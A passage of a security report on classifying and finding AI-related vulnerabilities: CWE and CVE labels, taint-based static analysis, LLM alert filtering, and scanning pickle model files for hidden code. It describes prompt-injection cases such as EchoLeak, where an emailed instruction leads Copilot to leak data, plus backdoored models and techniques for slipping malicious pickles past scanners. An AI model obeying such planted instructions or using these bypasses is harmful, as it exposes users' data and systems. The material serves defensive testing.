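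In the other example, the developer's instructions contain a secret token, and the fix is a further instruction not to reveal it. MITRE considers the risk "significantly mitigated" by this, which seems inconsistent with its own statement that a model often cannot tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which is much better. It advises testers to repeat each attack several times, because an LLM's answers vary, and to test again whenever the model or its weights change. Ten runs may not be enough, because an attack that works one time in twenty has about a 60% chance of failing all ten times.

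CWE-1426 is the failure to check what a generative model produces. If the summary contained a script and the official's web page displayed it without encoding, the official's browser might run the script. MITRE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* discourages analysts from using this label because they often misapply it. It suggests CWE-116 when the product should have encoded the output, CWE-94 when it runs the output as code, and CWE-77 for most prompt injection.

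The advice on CWE-77 conflicts with CWE-1427, which MITRE added in November 2024 and allows as a label. MITRE cautions that CWE-1427 may be wrong when the instructions arrive through a third party's document, as they would in a social services report. Two careful testers could therefore label the same flaw differently. VulDB, a vulnerability database that issues CVE entries, gave a November 2026 flaw in the coding tool DeepSeek-Reasonix both CWE-1427 and CWE-349 (accepting untrusted data along with trusted data). The benefits company should pick a labeling convention and write it down.

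CWE-1434 concerns the settings of a generative model, such as temperature, which controls how random its output is. MITRE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters* describes a coding assistant with its temperature set to 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2 with a default of 1. The higher setting makes the assistant more likely to recommend a software package that does not exist. An attacker can guess the invented name and publish a malicious package under it. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces the risk but does not remove it, so MITRE also recommends checking that each package exists and comes from a trusted party. The weakness could affect the benefits company even if its product contains no LLM, because its developers may use such an assistant. As of September 2025, MITRE knew of no CVE entry that was a clear example of this weakness.

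None of the four entries lists static code analysis as a way to detect the weakness. MITRE recommends attacking the running system, reviewing the design, or both.

The current CWE release is newer than the April shortlist. MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026) announced 16 new weaknesses on 28 October, for a total of 956. Entries can now specify the stage of AI development, such as training or prompting, at which a mistake arises or a test can find it. MITRE expects to revise the AI shortlist often, so the company should check the current version before it chooses its labels. It may also have to update tools that read CWE data, because the format has changed.

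### Which AI flaws get a CVE entry

An AI flaw is most likely to get a CVE entry when it affects the security of an identifiable product whose supplier can fix it. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, gives an example from GitLab, a platform where developers store code and discuss problems. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The entry, CVE-2024-3303, lists three affected version ranges, and GitLab's customers could fix the flaw by upgrading to 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2.

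Cloud services can get CVE entries too. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's emails and documents. In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security described how an attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email, follow the instructions and leak internal data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A component inventory would not have helped them find the flaw.

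AI companies can issue CVE entries themselves. OpenAI's (2025) CVE assignment policy covers technical flaws that outsiders report and that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data.

The CVE Program published a post on AI-related vulnerabilities in February 2025, and its AI working group has drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to minutes of the CVE Board, the draft is meant to explain when flaws such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files should get a CVE identifier. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

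A classifier's general sensitivity to adversarial examples does not fit this scheme. Suppose testers find that small changes to occupation and area switch some of the benefits model's decisions from refusal to grant. Earlier versions of the model probably have the same problem, as do other companies' models trained on similar data, so there is no single faulty version. There is also no patch, because retraining would make the tested attacks less successful but leave others unaffected. An entry would have to list every version as affected and none as fixed, so the people running the system could not act on it.

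Adversarial examples can still lead to a CVE entry in some products. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a flaw in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login, that let an attacker with local access pass as someone else. The entry carries the label CWE-1039 and names Windows 10 version 1809. The altered input defeats a specific security check in a product version that Microsoft can update. By the same reasoning, a crafted application that reliably won a grant from one version of the benefits system might well qualify for an entry.

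### The dispute over entries for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* opposes giving models their own CVE entries. NVIDIA argues that in an extraction attack, the model is only working normally, and the fault lies with an application that allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail. An entry for the application would at least identify something a developer can change, such as a limit on queries.

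NVIDIA releases models itself, so it has an interest in the answer. Its argument is sound for extraction but less convincing for membership inference. NVIDIA attributes that attack partly to overfitting, where the model has learned its training records too closely. Overfitting is a property of the trained weights, so a query limit slows the attacker down, but the company has to retrain the model to remove the cause. MITRE separates code from model less sharply than NVIDIA does, since a weakness in CWE is insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data.

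By contrast, Keller points out in *No CVE, no problem* that CVE identifiers let defenders connect advisories, scanners and patches from different suppliers. AI has no equivalent standard, and Keller blames this for inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new standards for AI vulnerabilities to become part of the CVE Program. Both pieces come from companies that sell security products.

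CVE entries probably make the most sense for a backdoored model that thousands of people have downloaded from a public repository. Such a model has a name and a version, and users can delete it, so an entry would work much as it does for a software library. An entry would add little for a model that one company trained for its own product, however serious the flaw, because the company can tell its customers directly.

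### How much is conventional

MITRE reports that many published AI vulnerabilities stem from mistakes common to most kinds of software. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result from 854 machine-learning repositories. The most frequent problems were denial of service, improper input validation and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The dependencies behind the most severe vulnerabilities included the machine-learning library TensorFlow, but also the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the text editor Vim.

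That ranking mixes causes with effects such as denial of service. The paper also wrongly gives GPT-2, a language model, as an example of a convolutional neural network. The broad picture is still plausible, because AI software depends on a great deal of ordinary software.

CVE entries rarely carry the AI-specific labels. In mid-November 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page by Luxembourg's incident response centre, listed 29 CVE entries with CWE-1427. The CVE catalogue had gained roughly 148,000 entries since the start of 2025, so this is about one in 5,000. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three with CWE-1426, one of them in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. Both counts are minimums, because an issuer can choose CWE-77 or leave the weakness field empty.

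Larger totals depend on what people count. Wallarm, a company that secures the interfaces between programs (APIs), reported more than 400 AI-related vulnerabilities for 2024. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* objects that this included almost anything related to an API, and itself finds relatively few AI-specific flaws. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) more helpfully sorts the CVE entries of 2021 to 2025 into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial AI. But any count based on CVE entries will make AI vulnerabilities look mostly conventional, because the catalogue leaves out most flaws in learned behaviour. These figures therefore justify doing ordinary security work on an AI system, but not skipping attacks on the model.

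### From an ATLAS technique to a test

Other catalogues do record attacks on learned behaviour. MITRE ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems, describes attackers' goals and techniques, along with real cases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems, whether or not anyone attacked them. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records failures of models and datasets, including biased output. ATLAS is far from complete. Of the 93 threats that Foundjem and colleagues gathered, 26 came from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers.

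A tool cannot match these records against a component inventory, but a developer can turn them into tests. To test for evasion, one of the techniques in ATLAS, the developer first works out what access an attacker would have. An applicant can only submit applications and see the decisions, which is called black-box access. Someone inside a local authority could copy the model file and study its weights, which is called white-box access and allows much stronger attacks. The company delivers the model to every customer, so it should test attacks with both kinds of access. It should also search for public information about the model, as attackers in ATLAS do, because a tender document may describe the model in detail.

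The developer then decides which changes the attacker could make. An applicant can misstate an occupation or reword the PDF, but cannot alter the land registry record that the system retrieves. The developer also needs to define failure, for example as a permitted change that turns a clear refusal into a grant within 20 applications. An attacker with a copy of the model can practise without limit, so the white-box test should not cap the number of attempts. The developer runs the attack on a test copy, labels each success CWE-1039 and saves the input so that automated tests can replay it after every retraining.

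## Static analysis of source code (SAST)

No catalogue lists the flaws in code that the benefits company's own developers wrote, so the company has to find them itself. SAST is usually the first practice to try because it needs only the source files. A developer can scan a function minutes after writing it, before there is a system to run.

### From source text to a reported path

A SAST tool first parses the code into an abstract syntax tree, which splits each statement into its parts, such as a function call, the function's name and its arguments. Simple tools, such as the free Python scanner Bandit, only search this tree for risky patterns. *SecDrift* (2026) links Bandit's rules B602, B605 and B607 to command injection (CWE-78), and B301 and B403 to unsafe deserialization (CWE-502).

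A match shows that a risky call exists, but not whether an attacker can influence it. To find that out, a tool has to trace how data moves through the program. It builds a control-flow graph, which records which statements can run after each statement, including through branches, loops and jumps to error handlers. It also builds a call graph, which links each function call to the code it may run. The tool uses both graphs to work out the data flow, meaning which later statements can use a value that an earlier one produced.

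Rules then label certain places in the code. A source is a place where outside data enters, such as a form field. A sink is an operation that hostile data could make dangerous, such as a database query. A sanitiser is a function that makes data safe for a particular use. Taint analysis marks the data from every source as tainted, removes the mark at a suitable sanitiser, and reports each path on which tainted data reaches a sink. Taint analysis is the most common technique in research. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger found in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) that, of 246 security analysers, 169 use data-flow analysis, mostly to track taint, and 40 use pattern matching.

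### An uploaded filename in the benefits system

Suppose the benefits service's PDF library fails on some older files, and a developer adds a fallback that runs `pdftotext`, a command-line program:

```python
def receive_report(request):
    upload = request.files["report"]
    path = store(upload, upload.filename)
    return extract_text(path)

def store(upload, name):
    path = f"{UPLOAD_DIR}/{name}"
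    upload.save(path)
    return path

def extract_text(path):
    result = subprocess.run(f"pdftotext {path} -",
                            shell=True, capture_output=True)
    return result.stdout
```

The source is `upload.filename`, because the applicant controls the file name that the browser sends. The analyser adds this value to a worklist, a list of tainted values still to follow. `receive_report` passes the value to `store`, so the parameter `name` becomes tainted, and then `path`. The call `upload.save(path)` is a sink for path traversal (CWE-22), because a name with folder separators could put the file outside the upload folder. The analyser reports this data flow and continues.

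`store` returns the tainted `path` to its caller, which passes it to `extract_text`. There it becomes part of a shell command, which is a sink for operating-system command injection (CWE-78). The shell treats some characters as instructions, so an applicant could run commands on a local authority's server by including those characters in a filename.

Each newly tainted value goes on the worklist, and the analysis ends when the list is empty. It has then reached a fixed point, where another pass over the code would add nothing. The analyser reaches this point even if the code contains loops, because it tracks a finite number of variables at a finite number of places and adds each combination only once. It also saves a summary of each function (for example, if `name` is tainted, so is the result) and reuses it wherever the code calls that function. *PyFlow* (Gu, Yan and Yao, 2026) describes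 an open-source analyser for Python that works this way and can print the whole path from source to sink, which helps because a developer can check six steps much faster than three functions.

The corrected version never uses the applicant's filename:

```python
def receive_report(request):
    path = store(request.files["report"])
    return extract_text(path)

def store(upload):
    path = UPLOAD_DIR / f"{uuid4()}.pdf"
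    upload.save(path)
    return path

def extract_text(path):
    result = subprocess.run(["pdftotext", str(path), "-"],
                            capture_output=True, check=True, timeout=30)
    return result.stdout
```

The service now generates a random name, which closes both paths. It also passes the command as a list, so Python starts `pdftotext` directly and no shell interprets the text.

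The standard Python function `shlex.quote` neutralises special characters for the shell. Wrapping the old path in it would be a smaller fix, but it would stop only the command injection and leave the path traversal, because folder separators are harmless to a shell. A good analyser therefore has to account for which vulnerabilities each sanitiser prevents. PyFlow does this by removing only the category of taint that the sanitiser deals with.

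Bandit would still report the corrected code under B607, because the call gives the program's name without its full path. The missing path hardly matters inside a container that the company builds itself, but somebody has to read the alert and decide that.

### Why no analyser can be exact

No analyser can report every reachable flaw in every program and nothing else. Suppose one could, and add a vulnerable line to the end of any program without flaws. The new program has a reachable flaw exactly when the original program finishes running, so the analyser could tell whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this.

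The designer of a static analyser has to trade false alarms against missed vulnerabilities. An analyser that overestimates what a program can do will report paths that no real input can take. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small Java test programs. The program stores a fixed text under one key of a map and the user's input under another, then reads back the fixed text and puts it in a system command. The command is harmless, but two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, both report it because they detect that user input went into the map and a value came out, without tracking which key the value came from.

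An analyser that skips what it can't resolve will miss flaws. PyFlow missed 17 of the 120 planted flaws in one of its tests because it had incomplete descriptions of some library code and could not resolve attributes whose names the program builds while running. Time limits also cause missed flaws. In a test on real projects, PyFlow did not finish analysing 45 of 206 program versions within ten minutes, and Gu and colleagues counted each of those as finding nothing.

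Most practical tools make both kinds of error. Their settings can shift the balance, but no setting removes either.

### What the false alarms cost

Suppose the benefits system has 2,000 places in its code that a tool could flag, and 20 of them are truly vulnerable. The tool has a recall of 60% and flags 5% of the safe places. It then produces:

- true alarms: 20 × 0.60 = 12
- false alarms: 1,980 × 0.05 = 99
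- precision: 12 ÷ (12 + 99) ≈ 11%

Checking all 111 alerts at 15 minutes each takes about 28 hours and still leaves eight flaws undetected. Fifteen minutes is realistic, since developers at the Chinese company Tencent spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alert, according to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

A tool that wrongly flags only 5% of safe code sounds accurate, but safe places outnumber vulnerable ones by 99 to 1. For the same reason, better recall does little for precision. A tool that found all 20 flaws with the same 5% would reach only 17%, while halving the 5% would give about 20%. (Papers use "false-positive rate" both for the share of safe places that a tool flags and for the share of its alerts that are wrong. In this example, the first is 5% and the second is 89%.)

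Developers expect a false-positive rate below 15–20% before they adopt a tool, according to *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026). If that rate means the share of alerts that are false, the benefits company could accept at most three false alarms alongside the 12 true ones. The tool could then flag at most 0.15% of the safe places, about a thirtieth of the rate in the example.

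Changing the rules can reduce false alarms. The same CodeQL paper describes refined queries for Java that removed 409 of 500 reviewed false alarms and kept seven of eight true ones. If those were all the alerts, precision rose from under 2% to about 7%. Eight true alarms are too few to estimate how often the refined queries would miss a flaw that the originals caught.

The usual alternative is to suppress individual alerts, which leaves the faulty rule in place. Xiong and Zhang cite research in which 50.8% of suppressions no longer suppressed any alert because the code had changed. These suppressions could still hide a later flaw, so the company should give each suppression a reason and a review date.

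### What the tools find in real code

Most evidence on SAST tools is weaker than one might expect from the number of papers. Only 39 of the papers that Hermann and colleagues surveyed report recall, which can only be measured on code whose flaws the researchers already know. Many papers test on a small set of programs, often fewer than 25, that the researchers picked themselves. Only 11.8% of papers report finding an exploitable vulnerability, and 18.3% report one that the software's developers confirmed or that got a CVE entry. The other findings may still matter, because many researchers may not have checked, but a buyer can't assume that they do.

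*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) provides an older baseline with a better design. Six analysers, run on 27 C programs containing 192 known vulnerabilities, missed between 47% and 80% of them. In earlier tests with artificial flaws, detection rates were often around 80%.

Combining tools reduced the share of vulnerabilities missed to between 30% and 69%, but raised the share of functions flagged by about 15 percentage points. If that is a share of all 55,203 functions in the test, reviewers would have to read about 8,300 more functions to find 40 to 65 more vulnerabilities. For a small company, that isn't worth the extra work unless it can filter the alerts with little effort.

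Python tools do no better. Gu and colleagues compared PyFlow with eight other tools on a benchmark that Liu, Wang and colleagues had built for a 2026 conference paper. The benchmark combines artificial programs with 108 published vulnerabilities from 62 open-source projects. These vulnerabilities cover six weakness types, including command injection, path traversal and unsafe deserialization.

| Tool | Recall, artificial programs | Recall, real vulnerabilities | Precision, real vulnerabilities |
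|---|---|---|---|
| PyFlow | 85.8% | 48.1% | 71.2% |
| Semgrep | 65.8% | 40.7% | 65.7% |
| Bearer | 59.2% | 35.2% | 62.3% |
| CodeQL | 40.8% | 31.8% | 72.3% |
| Bandit | 40.0% | 27.8% | 60.0% |
| Dlint | 49.2% | 26.9% | 72.5% |
| DevSkim | 8.3% | 13.0% | 82.4% |
| Snyk | 70.5% | 11.9% | 80.0% |
| Pysa | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |

The best tool still missed more than half of the real vulnerabilities. The ranking by recall also differs considerably between artificial and real programs. Snyk came second on artificial programs and second to last on real ones, so a company that chose its tool by the results on artificial programs could choose badly. Gu and colleagues compared their own tool, PyFlow, with others in default settings, which probably favours PyFlow somewhat.

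The precision figures are far higher than the 11% in the worked example, mainly because about half of the programs in the benchmark are vulnerable (108, compared with 98 repaired ones). Semgrep's figures correspond to about 44 flaws found and 23 false alarms on the 98 repaired programs. Tools should raise false alarms less often on ordinary safe code, because repaired programs closely resemble the vulnerable ones. However, flaws are also much rarer in real code bases than in the benchmark.

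Scanners look worse when a test counts every alert in a project. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested scanners on 26 small Python web applications that teachers and contest organisers had deliberately written with flaws. Semgrep's precision was 20.5% and its recall 17.5%. The paper also cites a Ghost Security report in which 99.5% of command-injection alerts in applications built with Flask, a Python web framework, were false. A command-injection alert about the fallback in the benefits system would be true, but a developer who had just dismissed two hundred others could easily dismiss it too.

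A clean SAST report is therefore weak evidence that code is safe. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) looks for flaws in Python files that pass both Bandit and Semgrep, partly by running the files.

### Python, notebooks and stored objects

Only six of the 246 analysers in the survey by Hermann and colleagues handle Python, compared with 99 for C and C++ and 86 for Java. Python is difficult to analyse, partly because its variables don't need declared types. In Java, the declared type of `reader` limits which methods the call `reader.parse(file)` can run. In Python, `reader` can be any object, so the tool has to consider every function called `parse` that might fit. Web frameworks such as Flask add to the difficulty because they call a developer's function when a request arrives, although no line in the developer's own code calls it. A tool without rules for Flask may therefore treat the function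 as dead code.

AI services also pass much of their data through libraries written in C or C++, such as PyTorch. When PyFlow has no definition for a function, it leaves the set of tainted values unchanged by default. If tainted text from an applicant's PDF passes through such a library, PyFlow could therefore treat the output as clean. The company can reduce these gaps by describing its main libraries to PyFlow and by adding type annotations, which PyFlow uses, to its own code.

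Data scientists often train models in notebooks, documents that mix code, text and results. A notebook file stores code as text inside a larger data format, so a scanner that only opens ordinary Python files skips it. Notebooks can also contain shell commands, which a normal Python parser rejects. People can run the cells in any order, so the data may not have flowed through the code in the order shown on the page. The benefits company can convert notebooks to plain Python before scanning them, but moving the code that produces the delivered model into ordinary files is safer. Somebody should also check the saved results, since they might show applicants' records or passwords.

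Loading stored objects is the weakness most typical of AI code. Taint analysis can miss it, because rules usually treat web requests as sources and files on the company's own disk as trustworthy. A model file in a shared folder would then count as clean, even if an intruder had replaced it. A simple pattern rule works better because it flags every call that loads a `pickle` file or a PyTorch model, wherever the data comes from. A service like this one has so few of these calls that a developer can check them all by hand. The rule checks only the loading code, so the model file itself needs a separate scan.

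### One unsafe pattern in several model servers

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found a dangerous call to `recv_pyobj()` in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for running its language models. The function comes from the Python library for ZeroMQ, a system that passes messages between programs. It takes a message from the network and rebuilds a Python object from it with `pickle`. Llama Stack did not check who had sent the message, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server. Meta switched to JSON, a format that holds only data, in October 2024. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-50050.

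Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the researchers then found nearly the same code in other projects that serve AI models (also covered in The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs*, November 2025). Developers had copied files from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but it does not say what share of them used `pickle`.

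Each project needed its own fix and its own CVE entry. In May 2025, vLLM received CVE-2025-30165 and made a newer engine without the flaw its default. That month, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) began verifying messages with a cryptographic code. Modular's Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) replaced `pickle` in June. When Oligo Security published its report, SGLang had only incomplete fixes, and Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, was still vulnerable.

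Component analysis could have detected the flaw in Llama Stack from October 2024, but it would have missed the copy in vLLM for another seven months because that copy did not yet have its own CVE entry. A code rule that flags every call to `recv_pyobj()` would have found each copy as soon as somebody wrote the rule, regardless of the product's name.

But the rule has to name the right function. The projects' own code calls `recv_pyobj()`, and the ZeroMQ library uses `pickle` internally, so a rule that searches only for `pickle` could find nothing in the projects. A rule that matches only direct calls would miss this use even in the library, because the code passes `pickle.loads` to another function as an argument. A team that learns of a flaw like this should write a rule for the exact call and run it on its own source code and that of its main dependencies. If the benefits company added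 a language model to summarise reports and ran it on one of these servers, that search would take minutes.

If Nvidia's fixed code verifies the message but then makes the same call, a simple rule will still flag it, so a person has to confirm that the verification comes first.

### Language models that sort the alerts

LLMs can now do much of the work of separating real alarms from false ones. Du and colleagues tested them on 433 alarms from Tencent's own analyser, of which 328 were false. The best method, which combined an LLM with further static analysis, removed 94–98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real ones. Across the methods tested, checking an alarm took between 2 and 110 seconds and cost between $0.0011 and $0.12.

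In the worked example, a filter that removes 95% of the 99 false alerts leaves about five. If it also drops one of the 12 true alerts, the developers get 16 alerts, 11 of them true, and review them in four hours instead of 28. The tool and filter together would then find 11 of the 20 flaws, compared with 12 for the tool alone. Even at Tencent's highest price, filtering all 111 alerts costs about $13.

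The benefits company might not do as well, because Tencent's alarms concerned null pointers, reads and writes outside an array, and division by zero, while the company's main concerns are injection and deserialization. Xiong and Zhang studied a case closer to the company's, giving alerts to LLM agents that could open other files and look for evidence over several steps. On the OWASP Benchmark, at least one of four scanners had flagged over 92% of the safe programs, and the best agent reduced this to 6.3%. The agents easily filtered injection alerts. Most of the remaining errors involved cryptography and security policy, where the answer depends on what an organisation allows.

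The OWASP programs are public, so the models may have learned the answers in training. Xiong and Zhang therefore also used C and C++ alerts that postdate the models' training data. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 identified 95.5% of the false alarms, while the same model with a single prompt identified 36.4%. Both figures are consistent with a set of just 22 false alarms, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is large. Agents helped less with weaker models, and DeepSeek's model did best without an agent.

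An LLM's verdict also depends on the scanner output it receives. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave 11 model configurations C and C++ functions with notes from an analyser, some of them deliberately false. False alarms, such as a note that a repaired function still lacked a safety check, never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. True notes barely helped, while false assurances that a missing check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points.

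This matters for taint analysis, which produces an assurance whenever it treats a value as sanitised. In the benefits system, a note that `shlex.quote` had cleaned the filename might lead a model to judge the path traversal safe as well. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when they had the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then showed it which notes were wrong. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for a second was about half that and not statistically significant.

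Two other designs limit the damage from a bad verdict. *QASecClaw* (2026) keeps every alert in a batch if the LLM fails, times out or returns an unreadable answer, so a technical fault can't hide flaws. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), the LLM only writes the surrounding code that a conventional analyser needs to examine one warning in context, and the analyser gives the verdict. The researchers tested this on 160 false alarms and 40 confirmed bugs in Android's Linux drivers. Their analyser handles C, so the benefits company could copy the idea but not use the tool. Keeping alerts after a failure takes a few lines of code, and any company that filters alerts with an LLM should do it.

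### Language models that find flaws themselves

LLMs can also search code for vulnerabilities without a scanner's alerts. In the test by Pellew and Raza, each general-purpose model worked as an agent that could read files, search them and run commands. All models got the same instructions. The applications contained 676 known vulnerabilities and 120 traps, which are safe pieces of code that look dangerous.

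| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Cost per 100,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 38.8% | 80.9% | $25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 49.8% | $83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 49.1% | $136 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.3% | 45.0% | $11 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 92.7% | 26.3% | $84 |
| GitHub SecLab agent with GPT-5.4 | 60.5% | 7.7% | $125 |
| Snyk | 28.2% | 16.7% | varies |
| Semgrep | 20.5% | 17.5% | varies |
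| SonarQube | 61.1% | 6.5% | varies |

Most of the LLMs found at least twice as many flaws as the best rule-based tool, with far fewer false alarms. Pellew and Raza report that recall for command injection, the weakness in the PDF fallback, was 83% for LLMs and 24% for rule-based tools. The SecLab agent did badly because it examines only three to five threat types per project.

Pellew and Raza work for the company that makes Kolega.Dev, which comes first in their ranking. The ranking weights recall nine times as heavily as precision. With equal weights, Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first and Kolega.Dev drops to sixth. Pellew and Raza disclose the conflict of interest and publish their data and scoring code, so others can check the figures.

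The applications are a bigger problem than the conflict of interest. They contain about one flaw per 30 lines, far more than normal code. Precision falls when flaws are rarer, for LLMs as for other tools, so it would probably be lower in the benefits system. The applications are also public, so the models may have seen their flaws in training. But the LLMs' recall would have been higher if they had finished every application. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 23 of 26, and Pellew and Raza counted every flaw in the other three as missed. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

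At these prices, scanning a service of 20,000 lines once with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $17. That is cheap if the company scans weekly or before a release, but it adds up if the company scans everything after each small change. An LLM can also give different answers on different runs, which makes it hard to show an inspector that a flaw has gone. A rule-based scan gives the same result for the same code and rules. PyFlow's core analysis took a median of 7 seconds on the projects it finished, so a rule-based scan like this can run after every change, as AESIA's "continuous SAST" suggests. The company could run rule-based scans on every change and use an LLM less often to look for flaws the rules miss.

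Practitioners seem fairly satisfied with such tools. *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey of 60 security practitioners, in which 69% of those who used AI tools were satisfied with them. False alarms, missing context and lack of trust were still common complaints. The respondents all came from a single freelancing website, so they may not represent security teams in companies.

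Many developers now ask an LLM to repair the flaw as well. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of making code from five models safer. Some of the changes introduced new weaknesses, often improper input validation (CWE-20) in code that the model had added to clean the input. No method removed every weakness across all models and scenarios. The study used CodeQL to decide which code was safe, but CodeQL found only about a third of the real Python vulnerabilities in the test by Gu and colleagues, so the repaired code probably had more flaws than the study counted. After an LLM repairs code, the benefits company should scan the whole changed function again, and a developer should read any new code that claims to clean input.

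## Scanning model files and searching for backdoors

A code rule that flags `torch.load` checks the line that opens the benefits model, but not the file itself. Someone who can alter that file can add code that runs as soon as the service loads it, or plant a backdoor in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as the first defence against hidden code, and treats poisoned weights as a separate problem.

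AESIA's advice on backdoors does not distinguish hidden code in model files from poisoned weights. Static and dynamic analysis are both suited to finding hidden code, but SAST and DAST are the wrong tools for it. SAST doesn't normally open model files, and DAST starts only once the service is running, when the hidden code has already run. Specialised scanners apply both kinds of analysis to the model file itself. SAST can't help against poisoned weights, and DAST would be very unlikely to detect them.

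### How a pickle file runs code

PyTorch's usual file format relies on `pickle`, and a pickle file is really a small program. Python's loader carries out its instructions one at a time and keeps the intermediate results in a pile called a stack. Most instructions only add a number or a piece of text. These harmless ones rebuild an empty ordered dictionary, the kind of container in which PyTorch usually keeps a model's weights:

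```
PROTO        2
GLOBAL       'collections OrderedDict'
EMPTY_TUPLE
REDUCE
STOP
```

`GLOBAL` fetches a function or class by name, importing its module if necessary. `EMPTY_TUPLE` supplies an empty list of arguments, and `REDUCE` makes the call. The loader would call almost any other function on the machine in the same way, including one that starts programs or deletes files. Because the call happens during loading, inspecting the loaded model is too late.

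A disassembler such as Python's `pickletools` prints these instructions without running them. A static scanner uses one to collect every name the file would import, then compares the names with a list. A dynamic scanner loads the file in a closed environment and records what the program does, such as opening files or starting other programs. Dynamic scanning takes longer and reveals only what happens in that run. One sample file in *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) first checks whether it is in a virtual machine, and does nothing harmful if it is.

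Malicious files are rare, but they do occur. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models (roughly one in 8,000), and another that found 14 among 12,793 (roughly one in 900). The searches used different tools and samples, so neither rate is a good estimate of the chance that a given download is malicious.

### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

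Many scanners use a list of forbidden functions. Anything not on the list passes, so the scanner's developers have to think of every dangerous function in Python and in thousands of add-on packages. A scanner can instead use a list of permitted functions and reject everything else. The benefits model, for example, needs only a few functions to rebuild its weights. If the developers forget to list one of them, the scanner raises a false alarm rather than letting an attack through.

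CVE-2025-1716 shows the problem with forbidden lists. The open-source scanner picklescan, which Hugging Face uses, did not list Python's package installer, pip, so a malicious file could use pip and still pass the scan. MITRE's official record, *picklescan* (2025), classifies the flaw as CWE-184, an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. Version 0.0.21 added pip to the list, according to Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1716*, which recommends version 0.0.22 or later because it blocks more functions. After the fix, picklescan still relied on a forbidden list.

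Sonatype names two other picklescan bypasses from 2025 that didn't involve the list. One used unusual file extensions, and the other used altered flags in a ZIP archive (CVE-2025-1945). The general fix is to scan everything the loader would open, whatever its name, and to reject any archive the scanner can't read properly.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways that five AI frameworks load pickle files, and existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. It also describes functions in other libraries that an attacker could misuse. Attacks using these functions had an 89% bypass rate against the best scanner. Another nine attacks relied on making the scanner crash, and seven of them got past every scanner. A company can guard against these by treating a crashed scan as a failed check. Scanners have since improved, and Pradhan and colleagues report that six out of eight detect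 a sample from this line of attack.

Allowlists can fail too. *PickleBall* (2025) describes a file that got past the scanner ModelScan because its harmful function appeared to belong to a permitted module. A dynamic scanner detected the file, but only after the function had been called. Permitting specific functions instead of whole modules prevents this bypass.

ShadowPickle goes further by replacing the code behind a permitted name while keeping the name unchanged. This variant had an evasion rate of 63% across scanners. It also bypassed PyTorch's weights-only loading, which could already be bypassed in another way through CVE-2025-32434. Scanners therefore also need to check that each permitted name still refers to the original library code. The defences that Pradhan and colleagues propose improved detection but still missed some attacks.

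### Formats without code, and signatures

It is safer to avoid pickle altogether. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, starts with a header that lists each block of weights by name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the service has to bring its own code for the network's structure:

```python
model = BenefitsModel()
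model.load_state_dict(load_file("benefits.safetensors"))
```

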